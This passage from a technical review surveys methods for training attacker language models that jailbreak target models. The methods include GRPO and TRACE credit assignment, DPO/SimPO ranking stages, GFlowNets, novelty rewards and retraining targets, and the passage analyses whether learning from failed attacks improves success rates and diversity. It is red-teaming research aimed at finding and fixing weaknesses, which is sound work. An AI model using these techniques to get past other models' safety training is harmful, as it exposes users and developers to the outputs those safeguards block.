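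| Turn | Success: multiplier | Success: weight | Failure: multiplier | Failure: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | +1.25 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.83 | +3.17 | 2.60 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 0.72 | +1.25 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.72 | +1.25 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | +1.73 | 0.60 | −0.35 |

No multiplier can fall below 0.6, so reweighting a failed conversation still penalises every turn. A helpful turn may be penalised less than under plain GRPO, but it can't get a positive weight, whereas in TROJail it could.

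TRACE uses what usually happens in successful conversations to identify what went wrong in failed ones. This works if failed turns are bad because they deviate from that pattern. But an unusual turn that needed only a better follow-up would get the most blame.

The multipliers also depend on how the conversation turned out, so the earlier formula for ∇p no longer guarantees that the average update raises the success rate. Support for TRACE therefore has to come from experiments.

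The refusal penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for any turn that the target refuses, even if the conversation later succeeds. He et al. left it out when they trained one attacker against two targets, to improve the attacker's transfer to other targets.

### What redistribution added

For the ablation, He and colleagues trained a separate Qwen2.5-3B attacker against each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Conversations could last up to five turns. The table gives ASR@1 averaged over the three targets and three benchmarks.

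| Training | Average ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 29.01% |
| GRPO | 72.37% |
| GRPO with success-side credit | 77.45% |
| GRPO with success-side and failure-side credit | 81.58% |
| Full TRACE, with the refusal penalty | 84.96% |

Failure-side credit added about four points on average, with gains of 6.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 4.6 on gpt-oss-20b and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. This is evidence that distributing the blame unevenly can help.

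It isn't evidence that failures belong in training, because plain GRPO and all the versions built on it already penalise them. Testing whether failures belong there would require another run with success-side credit and no weight on failed conversations.

He and colleagues didn't test failure-side credit without success-side credit, so its effect alone is unknown. The failure-side rule also uses a record of successes from an earlier training run. Some of the four points may come from that record, which a success-only attacker could also use. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between goals and between repeated attempts, but not between training runs.

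TROJail adds process rewards to GRPO, but it averaged 69.97% in the same evaluation, slightly below plain GRPO. The two runs differed in more than their rewards, because He and colleagues trained TROJail with its published code for 260 steps and their own GRPO attackers for 130. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, TROJail scored higher than plain GRPO, and the two papers' scores for the same attackers conflict elsewhere too. The benefit of process rewards may therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

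## Whether failures raise the success rate

In their ablation, He and colleagues trained every attacker with a penalty for failures, so the comparison does not show whether learning from failures raises the success rate. Testing that would require two attackers that differ only in whether training penalises failures.

### What a controlled test needs

Suppose a developer has one recorded pool of attempts and two copies of the same untrained attacker. Both copies could train by moving their weights in the direction

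Σ_successes ∇log π(x) − λ · Σ_failures ∇log π(x)

An attacker trained with λ = 0 learns only from successful attacks, while one trained with a positive λ also learns to make failed attacks less likely. Everything else, including any KL penalty, should be the same for both attackers.

Giving both attackers equal updates takes some care. If the pool has 3 successes among 20 attempts, one pass over it contains 3 examples for the attacker trained only on successes and 20 for the attacker trained on both. A better method is to put the same successes in each batch for both attackers and add failures for only one. The extra loss term for failures also changes the size of each step, so the developer should tune the learning rate separately for each attacker, with the same number of trials.

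Both attackers also need to get the same number of queries to the target model. Training on a fixed pool of attempts uses no new queries, but a developer who samples new attempts to decide when to stop training must allow both attackers the same number. If training is on-policy, both should get the same number of new attempts in every round.

A third attacker would make the test more informative. It would get the same penalty as the second, but on garbled or irrelevant text instead of the real failures. If it did as well as the second, the benefit wouldn't depend on what the target had refused.

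The final evaluation needs to use the same judge, held-out goals and number of attempts for every attacker. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. The evaluation also needs enough attempts to detect small differences. If two attackers succeed about 80% of the time and differ by four points, a test needs about 1,600 independent attempts per attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 attempts each, the difference would have to be about 22 points to have the same chance of being detected.

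Those calculations leave out variation between training runs, so each attacker also needs to be trained with several random seeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues used three seeds and 300 steps for each ablation, but they didn't vary whether failures counted.

No published study appears to have tested whether training an attacker model on failed attacks as well as successful ones raises its success rate. The closest comparisons either replace imitation with ranking or add a ranking stage after it. They used target models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are only of historical interest.

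### Replacing imitation with ranking

The closest comparison comes from Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*. Their attacker writes a readable suffix to append to a harmful request. It first learns by imitating general-purpose suffixes from another model, then improves in a loop:

1. The attacker writes candidate suffixes for a request.
2. A search method, latent Bayesian optimisation, predicts each suffix's score from the attacker's internal representation of it. The search tests only suffixes that look promising or whose scores are uncertain.
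3. A judge called GASPEval scores the target's responses on 21 criteria.
4. The suffix that drew the most harmful response becomes the preferred example, and weaker ones become the dispreferred examples.
5. The attacker trains on these examples with ORPO, which adds a ranking term to imitation.

Basani and Zhang also tried supervised fine-tuning in place of ORPO, and it gave a lower attack success rate. They show the difference in a chart without exact figures.

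If the supervised version imitated the same preferred suffixes, then in the first update the two versions differed only in the ranking term. After that, each attacker wrote its own candidates, so an attacker with a small early lead would have better suffixes to imitate. The final difference could therefore come partly from these new successes.

The dispreferred suffixes weren't always failures either. The second-best suffix may also have worked on an easy request, and even the preferred one may have failed on a hard request. The comparison favours ranking suffixes over imitating the best one, but it doesn't isolate what the attacker learned from failed attempts.

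The choice of judge also matters, because GASPEval both guided the training and scored many of the results. With ten attempts per request, the full method succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 71% of requests according to GASPEval, 34% according to StrongREJECT (a separate judge), and 1% according to keyword matching. An attacker trained on one judge's scores may improve much more by that judge's measure than by others.

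### Adding a ranking stage after imitation

*JailPO* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained two attackers from Llama-2-7B, one to reword harmful questions and the other to write templates that surround them. The attackers first learned to imitate GPT-3.5 examples, 5,220 for questions and 780 for templates. Each attacker then wrote ten new outputs for every original question or template. The researchers tested these outputs on Llama-2-7B, scored the responses with a classifier and formed 6,000 question pairs and 2,580 template pairs. They then trained the attackers on those pairs with SimPO.

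| Attacker | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 0.26% | 20.45% | 5.58% |
| Question attacker, imitation only | 3.06% | 36.14% | 27.28% |
| Question attacker, imitation then SimPO | 3.26% | 40.44% | 29.24% |
| Template attacker, imitation only | 4.09% | 45.06% | 20.22% |
| Template attacker, imitation then SimPO | 5.25% | 48.18% | 22.07% |

Imitation raised the average success rate by about 14 points, and SimPO added about 2.1 more. Li and colleagues report the SimPO gain as 2.44 points, which doesn't match their table. The smallest gain, 0.2 points, is one extra success in about 500 attempts.

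Even this modest gain can't be attributed to training on failures. The GPT-3.5 examples weren't filtered for success, so the imitation stage wasn't success-only training. SimPO was the first stage to use feedback from a target, and it also added new samples from the attacker, more target queries and another pass of training. Any of these could have produced the two points. The comparison lacks a control attacker trained in the last stage to imitate only the preferred prompts.

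The pairs may also have been noisy. When two prompts have the same score, the labelling rule, as written, still marks one as better. If each prompt had a 3% chance of success and were tried once, about 94% of random pairs would be ties. Li and colleagues add up the results of several queries, which reduces ties, but many would remain against a target that refuses nearly everything.

Li and colleagues also tried scoring the pairs with other target models. Scoring with Llama-2 produced better attackers than scoring with Mistral or Vicuna, which they attributed to Llama-2's stronger safety training. Limbach and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that training against a less robust target had helped their own best attacker. Neither result isolates the effect of the failures, because changing the scoring model also changes which prompts count as successes.

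The gain from a ranking stage is much larger in *Siren* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025), where the attackers hold conversations of three or four turns. To build the training data, Zhao and Zhang ran conversations against GPT-4o for 255 goals and kept those that drew a harmful response, up to the turn where it happened. They first trained the attacker to imitate these conversations, so this stage used only successes. They then trained it with DPO, using the successful prompts as the preferred examples.

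For the ablation, Zhao and Zhang used Mistral-7B as the attacker and the first 50 harmful requests in a public benchmark:

| Training | Mistral-7B as target | Qwen2.5-7B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 58% |
| DPO only | 52% | 48% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 86% | 86% |

Adding DPO to imitation raised the success rate by 18 and 28 points, or 9 and 14 more successful requests. The 28-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of requests, although another training run might have produced a different gain.

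However, Zhao and Zhang generated the dispreferred prompts with Baichuan-13B instead of using the attacker's own failures. Baichuan-13B was a weaker model that often wrote in the wrong language, ignored the required format or produced ineffective prompts. They chose its prompts because it had written them, not because a target had resisted them. The DPO stage could therefore have taught the attacker to follow instructions more closely without teaching it anything about the target. That stage also gave the attacker an extra round of training on successful prompts, and no other attacker got an extra round of imitation for comparison.

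The Baichuan prompts are similar to the garbled text that a third attacker would train on in a controlled test. If training on poor prompts from another model can add 18 to 28 points to the success rate, a similar gain from training on real failed attacks wouldn't show that the attacker had learned from what the target refused.

Siren also allows a comparison between single stages. Imitation alone did better than DPO alone against both targets, even though DPO had the successful prompts as well as the poor ones. The gaps were 16 and 10 points, which could be due to chance with only 50 requests, but Feng and colleagues' offline comparison shows mostly the same pattern.

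These results are compatible with GASP's, because ORPO includes imitation, while DPO alone can make successful prompts less likely. When DPO follows imitation, it at least starts from an attacker that already writes successful prompts fairly often. The comparisons suggest that ranking is more useful when it is added to imitation than when it replaces it, but none of them shows that the added information has to come from failures.

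### Whether the order of failed prompts matters

If an attacker learns from how its failures compare with one another, scrambling the comparison should make it less effective. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried this with an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. In each round, their system sorts 16 prompts by how likely each is to make the target begin its reply by agreeing. A model then reads a sample of them in that order, and its analysis guides the attacker's next instructions.

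They ran the system on ten goals, with a version of Llama-3-8B that had circuit breakers as the target, and changed the order in which that model saw the prompts:

| Order of the prompts | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10 of 10 |
| Reversed | 5 of 10 |
| Shuffled | 4 of 10 |

This exaggerates the importance of the order. Sabbaghi and colleagues picked the ten goals because the system had already achieved them with the correct order, so the first row could only be 10 of 10. The system samples its prompts at random and achieved 44% of goals against this target overall, so a second run with the correct order might well have missed some of the ten. If such runs achieved seven goals on average, about 15% of them would achieve five or fewer by chance.

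It is also odd that shuffling did at least as much damage as reversing, since a reversed list should mislead the system, while a shuffled one should only be uninformative. Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that the model reading the list gives extra weight to the last prompt, which is the best one when the order is reversed. With ten goals, a difference of one goal means little anyway.

Another of their experiments avoids the selection problem. On ten random goals, they measured how likely the attacker was to write each of its earlier prompts before and after it got new instructions. The new instructions generally favoured the prompts that had come closer to working, although the pattern weakened for the two worst prompts. So the ranking influenced what the attacker wrote next, but this experiment didn't measure whether the attacker succeeded more often.

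Graded scores may explain why the system kept improving. Against Llama-2-7B, 37% of its successes came after the third of 15 rounds, compared with 11% (two successes) for PAIR, an earlier method that revises prompts without using the target's probabilities. But the two methods also differ in other ways.

All of this concerns information in the attacker's context. Training might use the same information more effectively because it can combine thousands of attempts. It might also be less effective, because it replaces a written explanation with a single score.

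### Evidence from mathematical reasoning

Better-controlled comparisons exist for training language models to solve mathematics problems. Researchers use the same algorithms for this task, and a program can check each final answer. A failure here is a wrong answer.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares GRPO with rejection sampling, which samples several answers to each problem and trains the model to imitate only the correct ones. This is on-policy training on successes only, because the model generates new answers as it learns. Rejection sampling performed competitively with GRPO and proximal policy optimisation, both of which penalise wrong answers.

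In the study's ablations, most of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. A simpler algorithm that penalised those answers did worse. A baseline for the whole batch, suggested at the start of this reference, would let failures contribute to training even on goals with no successes, but in mathematics, at least, using more of the failures this way was harmful.

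*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about failures. It splits the training signal into a part that makes correct answers more likely and a part that makes wrong answers less likely, then trains models with each part alone. Penalising wrong answers alone improved on the untrained model and often matched GRPO. Reinforcing correct answers alone raised the success rate for a single attempt but did worse when the model had many attempts at each problem.

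It may seem strange that a model can improve without ever being rewarded for a correct answer. But if r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average update from fresh failures alone is

E[−(1 − r) ∇log π] = E[r ∇log π] − E[∇log π] = E[r ∇log π]

because E[∇log π] is zero. Penalising only failures therefore has the same expected first update as imitating only successes. The two methods separate later, through noise, finite samples and repeated updates.

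These two studies agree more than their titles suggest. For a single attempt, training on successes alone did nearly as well as methods that also used failures. Penalising failures helped most clearly with many attempts per problem, which corresponds to ASR@k with a large k.

### From mathematics to attackers

The algorithms and the algebra above apply directly to an attacker, because it also writes text, gets a score and can produce fresh attempts for each update. But several differences affect how useful its failures are.

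The most important factor is how often the model succeeds at the start. Suppose again that ∇log π has about the same length for every output. The mean squared length of the update from one attempt is then proportional to p for success-only training and to 1 − p for failure-only training, where p is the success rate. A mathematics model that solves 60% of its problems therefore gets a less noisy update from its failures than from its successes. For an attacker that succeeds 3.7% of the time, like the untrained one of 2022, training on failures alone gives about 26 times the squared noise of training on successes alone, so it would need roughly 26 times as many attempts to estimate the same direction equally well.

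If training removes failures with a total probability of q and rescales the probabilities of all other outputs proportionally, the success rate rises from p to p/(1 − q). To go from 60% to 80%, a model has to remove failures with a total probability of 25%. An attacker that starts at 3.7% would have to remove almost 93% to reach 50%. The mathematics results are therefore more relevant to attackers that already succeed fairly often than to those just starting against a hard target.

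A judge of harmful responses also makes more mistakes than a program that compares two numbers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes responses to malware requests that did contain code, although a rule-based detector had marked those attacks as failures. Which labels suffer most depends on the success rate. Suppose a judge misses 10% of true successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures:

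| True success rate | Recorded successes that are wrong | Recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 29% |

When attacks rarely work, failure labels are more reliable than success labels, and an attacker trained to imitate recorded successes copies many attacks that actually failed. Once most attacks work, nearly a third of those recorded as failures actually succeeded, and penalising them pushes the attacker away from attacks that work. GRPO makes this worse because it gives its largest penalties to an attack recorded as the only failure in its group. A developer might reasonably penalise failures less as the attacker improves.

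The target may also change, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem stays wrong. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, the attacker and target take turns training, switching every ten steps, so the results of old attempts soon reflect an earlier version of the target. If the target has become more robust, most prompts that failed before will still fail, but some that worked no longer will. Records of failures may therefore stay accurate longer than records of successes. This would help methods that store past attempts, but only if the target keeps getting more robust.

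Finally, a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, while many different attacks can achieve the same goal. An attacker that has found one of them can raise its success rate by repeating it, without learning from failures.

### The comparisons side by side

The table covers the three attacker studies above, Feng and colleagues' offline comparison, the prompt-order experiment and the two mathematics studies.

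| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | Which position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basani and Zhang | Imitation or ORPO | The pre-trained attacker and the search method, but not the suffixes after the first update | Ranking, though better fresh suffixes could explain part of the gain |
| Li and colleagues | Whether SimPO followed imitation | The base model, test questions and judge | Ranking, by about two points, with no control for extra training or target feedback |
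| Zhao and Zhang | Imitation, DPO or both | The base attacker and 50 test requests | Ranking after imitation, but with poor prompts from another model in place of the attacker's failures |
| Feng and colleagues, offline | Imitation or DPO | The benchmarks and targets | Discarding, in five of six comparisons |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | The order of earlier prompts | The attacker's weights, the goals and the target | None directly, though it suggests that graded failures carry information |
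| *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (mathematics) | Rejection sampling or reinforcement learning | The task and the automatic check of answers | Discarding, as nearly as good as penalising |
| *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (mathematics) | Training on correct answers, wrong answers or both | The task and the automatic check of answers | Penalising, mainly when each problem gets many attempts |

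## Whether failures make attacks more or less diverse

A developer who plans to fix the target needs to find many different attacks, so variety matters as well as the attack success rate. Penalising failures might increase variety, because lowering the probability of a failed prompt shifts probability to other prompts. But rewarding success can reduce it, because an attacker that always writes the same working prompt gets the same reward as one that writes a hundred different ones.

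### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose an attacker chooses among four prompts with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, computed with a softmax, π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_i is the score of prompt i. Penalizing prompt 1 moves the scores in the direction −∇log π_1. With a step of size one, the score of prompt 1 falls by 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and each other score rises by that prompt's own probability, so the most likely of the other prompts gains the most.

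| Prompt | Before | One penalty on prompt 1 | Five penalties on prompt 1 | One penalty on prompt 4 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

After one penalty on prompt 1, about 78% of the freed probability goes to prompt 2 and only 3% to prompt 4. The attacker's choice of prompts is slightly more varied than before. After five penalties it is less varied than at the start, because prompt 2 dominates.

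Penalising the rarest prompt immediately makes the attacker's prompts less diverse. The probability of prompt 1 rises to 0.81, while prompts 2 and 3 lose probability without being penalised. On-policy training seldom penalises the rarest prompt, but preference training on a fixed pool can do so repeatedly. In this simple model, each such step favours whatever the attacker already writes most.

Now suppose that prompt 1 fails and the other three work. Imitating the successes, in the proportions in which the attacker writes them, changes the four scores by −0.70, +0.47, +0.19 and +0.05. The penalty on prompt 1 changes the scores in the same direction, so it adds no variety that imitation wouldn't. But imitation of a fixed pool stops when the attacker matches the pool, at 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07 for the three working prompts, while repeated penalties keep changing the scores beyond that point.

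In a real language model, a penalty also lowers the probability of prompts that resemble the failed one. If prompt 2 were a paraphrase of prompt 1, more of the probability would go to prompts 3 and 4. Penalties could then push an attacker away from a whole kind of failing attack, which this example can't represent.

### Why reward training settles on a few prompts

Training on reward alone does not encourage an attacker to keep its prompts varied, but a KL penalty for departing from the original model π_ref helps. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal attacker writes each prompt x, with reward r(x), with probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Prompts with equal rewards therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under π_ref.

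However, judges rarely give equal rewards. If two working prompts score 0.95 and 0.85 and β is 0.02, training multiplies the first prompt's probability relative to the second's by e⁵, or about 148. With a light KL penalty, a small difference in the judge's confidence thus leads the attacker to produce one prompt almost to the exclusion of the other. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained with the lightest penalty fits this pattern, as it used the same word in 78% of its questions.

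Reward training doesn't always make an attacker's attempts less diverse. NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reported that diversity rose along with the attack success rate. In mathematics, models that learned only from penalties did well when they had many attempts per problem, which suggests they kept several ways of reaching an answer.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

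A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is trained to generate each prompt with probability proportional to its reward R(x), rather than to maximise reward. If four prompts have rewards of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their probabilities should be 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.24. The failed prompt, with a reward of 0.1, keeps a small probability, and no successful prompt gets most of the probability.

The usual loss, called trajectory balance, is

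L = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all prompts. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a failed prompt too often, the update makes it less likely, but only until its probability matches its reward. If the attacker writes it too seldom, the update makes it more likely. A successful prompt that takes more than its share also becomes less likely, which neither imitation nor ordinary reward training would do on purpose.

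Failures are so numerous that even small rewards for them add up. If there are 1,000 failed prompts for every successful one, and each failure has a reward of 0.01 and each success 0.9, an attacker that samples in proportion to reward succeeds only 8% of the time. Raising the rewards to the tenth power makes failures very unlikely to be sampled, but it also makes a prompt that scored 0.9 about 58 times as likely as one that scored 0.6. The developer has to choose a power that balances success against variety.

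Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied GFlowNets to attackers. Their reward is

R(x) = (judge's score)^(1/β) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where the judge's score is a geometric mean over several responses, and the second factor favours natural text. The two factors were hard to balance. Three grammatical prompts all had nearly perfect scores from the judge, but their log-likelihood terms were about −26, −83 and −88, so the reward strongly favoured the first.

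The researchers therefore added a second stage. They kept the prompts from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness, then trained the original attacker to imitate them. Imitation gives every kept prompt the same weight, which removes the large differences in reward. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2B and tried the resulting prompts on ten other models. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier.

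| Attacker | ASR, Gemma-2B | ASR, ten other targets |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

REINFORCE produced almost identical prompts, which failed on nearly all other targets. Lee's team measured variety by converting each prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averaging the cosine distance between pairs. When the GFlowNet was used without the imitation stage, changing β raised either its success rate or the average distance and lowered the other. Adding the stage kept both high across the range of β.

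This result supports success-only training more than it might seem to, because the best attacker learned only from prompts that had passed the thresholds. The GFlowNet stage stores every prompt with its reward, including failures, and those failures may have helped it find a varied set of successes. When the team used novelty-rewarded PPO instead to collect successes against Llama-2-7B, PPO found none, whereas the GFlowNet found 9,021. The comparison shows how much the search method mattered, but not how much the failures contributed to the search.

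### Comparing prompts in pairs

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability in GFlowNet training to Z. An error in log Z adds the same amount to the residual for every prompt. On fresh attempts this only adds noise, like a badly chosen constant baseline, but on stored attempts it also changes the average update.

Their loss compares two prompts, so Z drops out:

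L = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If one prompt scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the attacker should write the first eight times as often as the second. If it currently writes the first 20 times as often, the update makes the failed prompt more likely relative to the successful one, whereas DPO would push the ratio above 20.

Kwon and colleagues add two filters. The first drops any pair whose log rewards differ by no more than σ, which they set to 0.5, so the better prompt must score at least about 1.65 times as much as the worse one. This filter drops a pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, because the gap could come from chance variation in the target's responses or from the judge. It keeps a pair with scores of 0.01 and 0.02, even though both prompts failed and their scores differ by only 0.01. Dropping pairs doesn't change the ideal attacker as long as a chain of remaining pairs still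 connects any two prompts.

The second filter removes gibberish, to which the judge often gave scores of 0.2 or 0.3. These scores harm a GFlowNet more than an attacker that maximises reward, because a GFlowNet samples prompts in proportion to their reward and there is so much gibberish. If there were 1,000 gibberish prompts scoring 0.25 for every working prompt scoring 0.9, it would write gibberish more than 99% of the time. The filter averages the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in each prompt under a reference model, and penalises the prompt if the average is too low. Using only the least likely tokens avoids penalising a prompt merely for being long.

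The ablation shows what each part added:

| Training | Unique attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Either loss, no fluency filter | 0 | not given |
| Trajectory balance with fluency filter | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch average in place of log Z, with fluency filter | 106 | 91.4% |
| Pairwise loss with fluency filter | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise loss with both filters | 121 | 92.2% |

The fluency filter mattered most. It doesn't use the target's responses, so its benefit doesn't depend on learning what the target refuses. Replacing Z with something simpler also helped, but Kwon's team acknowledge that a plain batch average did about as well as comparing pairs. They argue that pairs are worthwhile because they allow small reward gaps to be dropped. Dropping those gaps added 13 unique attacks, which is roughly the standard deviation between runs in their main experiment, so the gain is uncertain.

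### Three unique attacks or 134

In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model, and the target was its instruction-tuned version. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and Kwon and colleagues clustered the successful ones, joining prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The figures are averages of three trials.

| Attacker | ASR | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
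| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.23% | 2 |
| DPO | 0.52% | 5 |
| PPO | 91.70% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.75% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 (published weights) | 7.36% | 75 |

PPO, the GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about equally often, so the differences in how many unique attacks they found reflect variety, not success rate. All three used low-scoring attempts in training, but PPO found one unique attack for every 313 successes and Stable-GFlowNet found one for every seven. Whether training on failures makes attacks less diverse evidently depends on the training objective.

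The poor result in the supervised row is not evidence against success-only training, because Kwon's team fine-tuned that attacker on existing collections of harmful requests rather than on prompts that had worked against the target. They also used it as the starting point for the attackers they trained with reward, so 0.23% is closer to a measurement before reward training than to the result of a competing method.

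DPO's five unique attacks are also hard to interpret. Only about five of its 1,024 prompts worked, and nearly all of those were different, so the experiment shows that DPO failed to learn, not that it lost variety. The success-only test would take the successful attacks that Stable-GFlowNet collected and train a new attacker to imitate them, as Lee's second stage did.

Even Stable-GFlowNet relied partly on carefully selected successes. A third of each training batch came from a store of earlier prompts, which accepted only prompts that differed enough from one another and had a reward above about 0.08. That threshold let in some failures, but the worst ones were not stored, so they affected training only when the attacker had just written them.

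### Paying the attacker for novelty

Another approach, proposed in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), keeps the reward for success and adds one for novelty. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains with PPO and earns a bonus for prompts that share few word sequences with its past prompts and whose embeddings are far from theirs.

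The novelty bonus can also reward failures. Suppose that success and novelty each contribute up to one point. A successful attack that repeats earlier ones might earn 1.0 and a novel failed attack 0.95, so training barely favors the success. If no attack succeeds, the update depends on novelty alone. This may be what happened in Lee's test against Llama-2-7B, where the attacker's prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.85 and none of them worked.

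Beutel and colleagues multiply the two parts instead. Their attacker writes a sequence of attacks on the same goal and can see its earlier attempts and how they scored. From the second attack on, its reward includes the factor

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

The attacker now gets almost no reward for a new attack that fails or for repeating one that succeeded. Earlier failures still affect the reward, because new attacks have to differ from them as much as from earlier successes.

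Beutel's team wanted attacks that differed in style as well as in subject. They used the embeddings of all the goals in a batch to find the directions that represent subject matter. They then removed those directions from each attack's embedding and compared what was left. They also penalised long attacks, because an attacker could otherwise make its attacks look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

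These results are against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs. Both diversity scores come from cosine similarity, and a higher score means more variety.

| Attacker | ASR | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for harm only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
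| Goal-specific reward, one attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Sequence of attacks, overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Sequence of attacks, style difference | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Much of the improvement came from giving each goal its own criterion and keeping the first attack close to an example, before the sequence reward was added. The style reward raised the style score, but results varied a lot between runs. The sequence attackers succeeded only 3% of the time by the goal-specific criteria, compared with 15% for the attacker that wrote one attack, so some of their extra variety may have come from attacks that strayed from the goal.

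The novelty reward did poorly in all three comparisons. But the people who ran each comparison were proposing a competing method, and the attack success rate in Beutel's runs had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. A more carefully tuned version of the reward might do better.

### Making old successes fail

*Active Attacks* changes the target instead of the reward. Yun and colleagues periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so prompts that used to earn a high reward fail. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its store of attempts and train it again. Because the old attacks now earn little reward, the attacker has to find others. Diversity stopped rising after five rounds.

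Finally, they gather the successful prompts from all rounds and train an attacker to imitate them. Their ordinary GFlowNet baseline ends with the same imitation stage and uses the same number of queries to the target, so the two attackers differ mainly in which successful prompts they learned to imitate.

To compare the two attackers, Yun's team fine-tuned one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts and had the other attacker try to break it. The *Active Attacks* attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other copy. The gap of 31 percentage points is convincing. The team presents the result as an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a number so close to zero.

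Retraining the target also made attackers trained with REINFORCE and novelty-rewarded PPO more effective in such tests, so its benefit isn't specific to GFlowNets. Retraining added about 6% to the training time. But outside testers of closed models can't use either this method or Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum.

This is the clearest case of failures adding variety. But these failures are attacks that the developer has already found and fixed, so each one rules out much more than an ordinary failure does.

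### Removing near-duplicate successes

A developer can also change which successes the attacker learns from. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B with DPO to attack Llama-3.1-8B. They tried each prompt five times. The chosen prompts worked every time and the rejected ones at most three times, so some "failures" were prompts that sometimes worked. They trained on nine of 14 safety policies and tested on all 14.

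To measure variety, they took up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, grouped their embeddings into topics and averaged the number of topics across policies.

| Training pairs | ASR | Topics per policy | Policies with an ASR above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 196.1 | 9 of 14 |
| 2,000 per policy, sampled at random | 56.2% | 181.9 | 13 of 14 |
| 2,000 per policy, thinned from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216.1 | 13 of 14 |
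| 2,000 per policy, thinned from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 12 of 14 |

Ordinary DPO made the attacker less diverse within each policy, where it found fewer topics, but more diverse across policies, because it broke more of them. The true drop in topics may be larger than measured, because an attacker with fewer than 1,000 successes for a policy has fewer prompts to group into topics.

Thinning had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues repeatedly removed one of the two most similar chosen prompts until 2,000 were left. With the larger starting pool, this nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered ASR by less than four points. Thinning changed the successes that the attacker learned to prefer, and a success-only attacker could train on the same thinned set. The comparison didn't include such an attacker, so it can't show whether the rejected prompts helped or hurt.

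### What the diversity measures count

| Measure | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between prompts | Lee and colleagues; Beutel and colleagues | Repetition of a few very different prompts |
| Number of clusters among successes | Kwon and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | The effect of the success rate and of the clustering rule |
| Distance between harm categories | Yun and colleagues | Variety within a category |
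| Success against a target retrained on another attacker's prompts | Yun and colleagues; Kwon and colleagues | Differences that the retraining happens to cover |

An attacker that split its attacks evenly between two completely unrelated prompts would have an average cosine distance of about 0.5. Stable-GFlowNet scored only 0.48 despite its 134 clusters. Jailbreak-R1 scored 0.80, so ranking the two by average distance gives the opposite order from ranking them by unique attacks.

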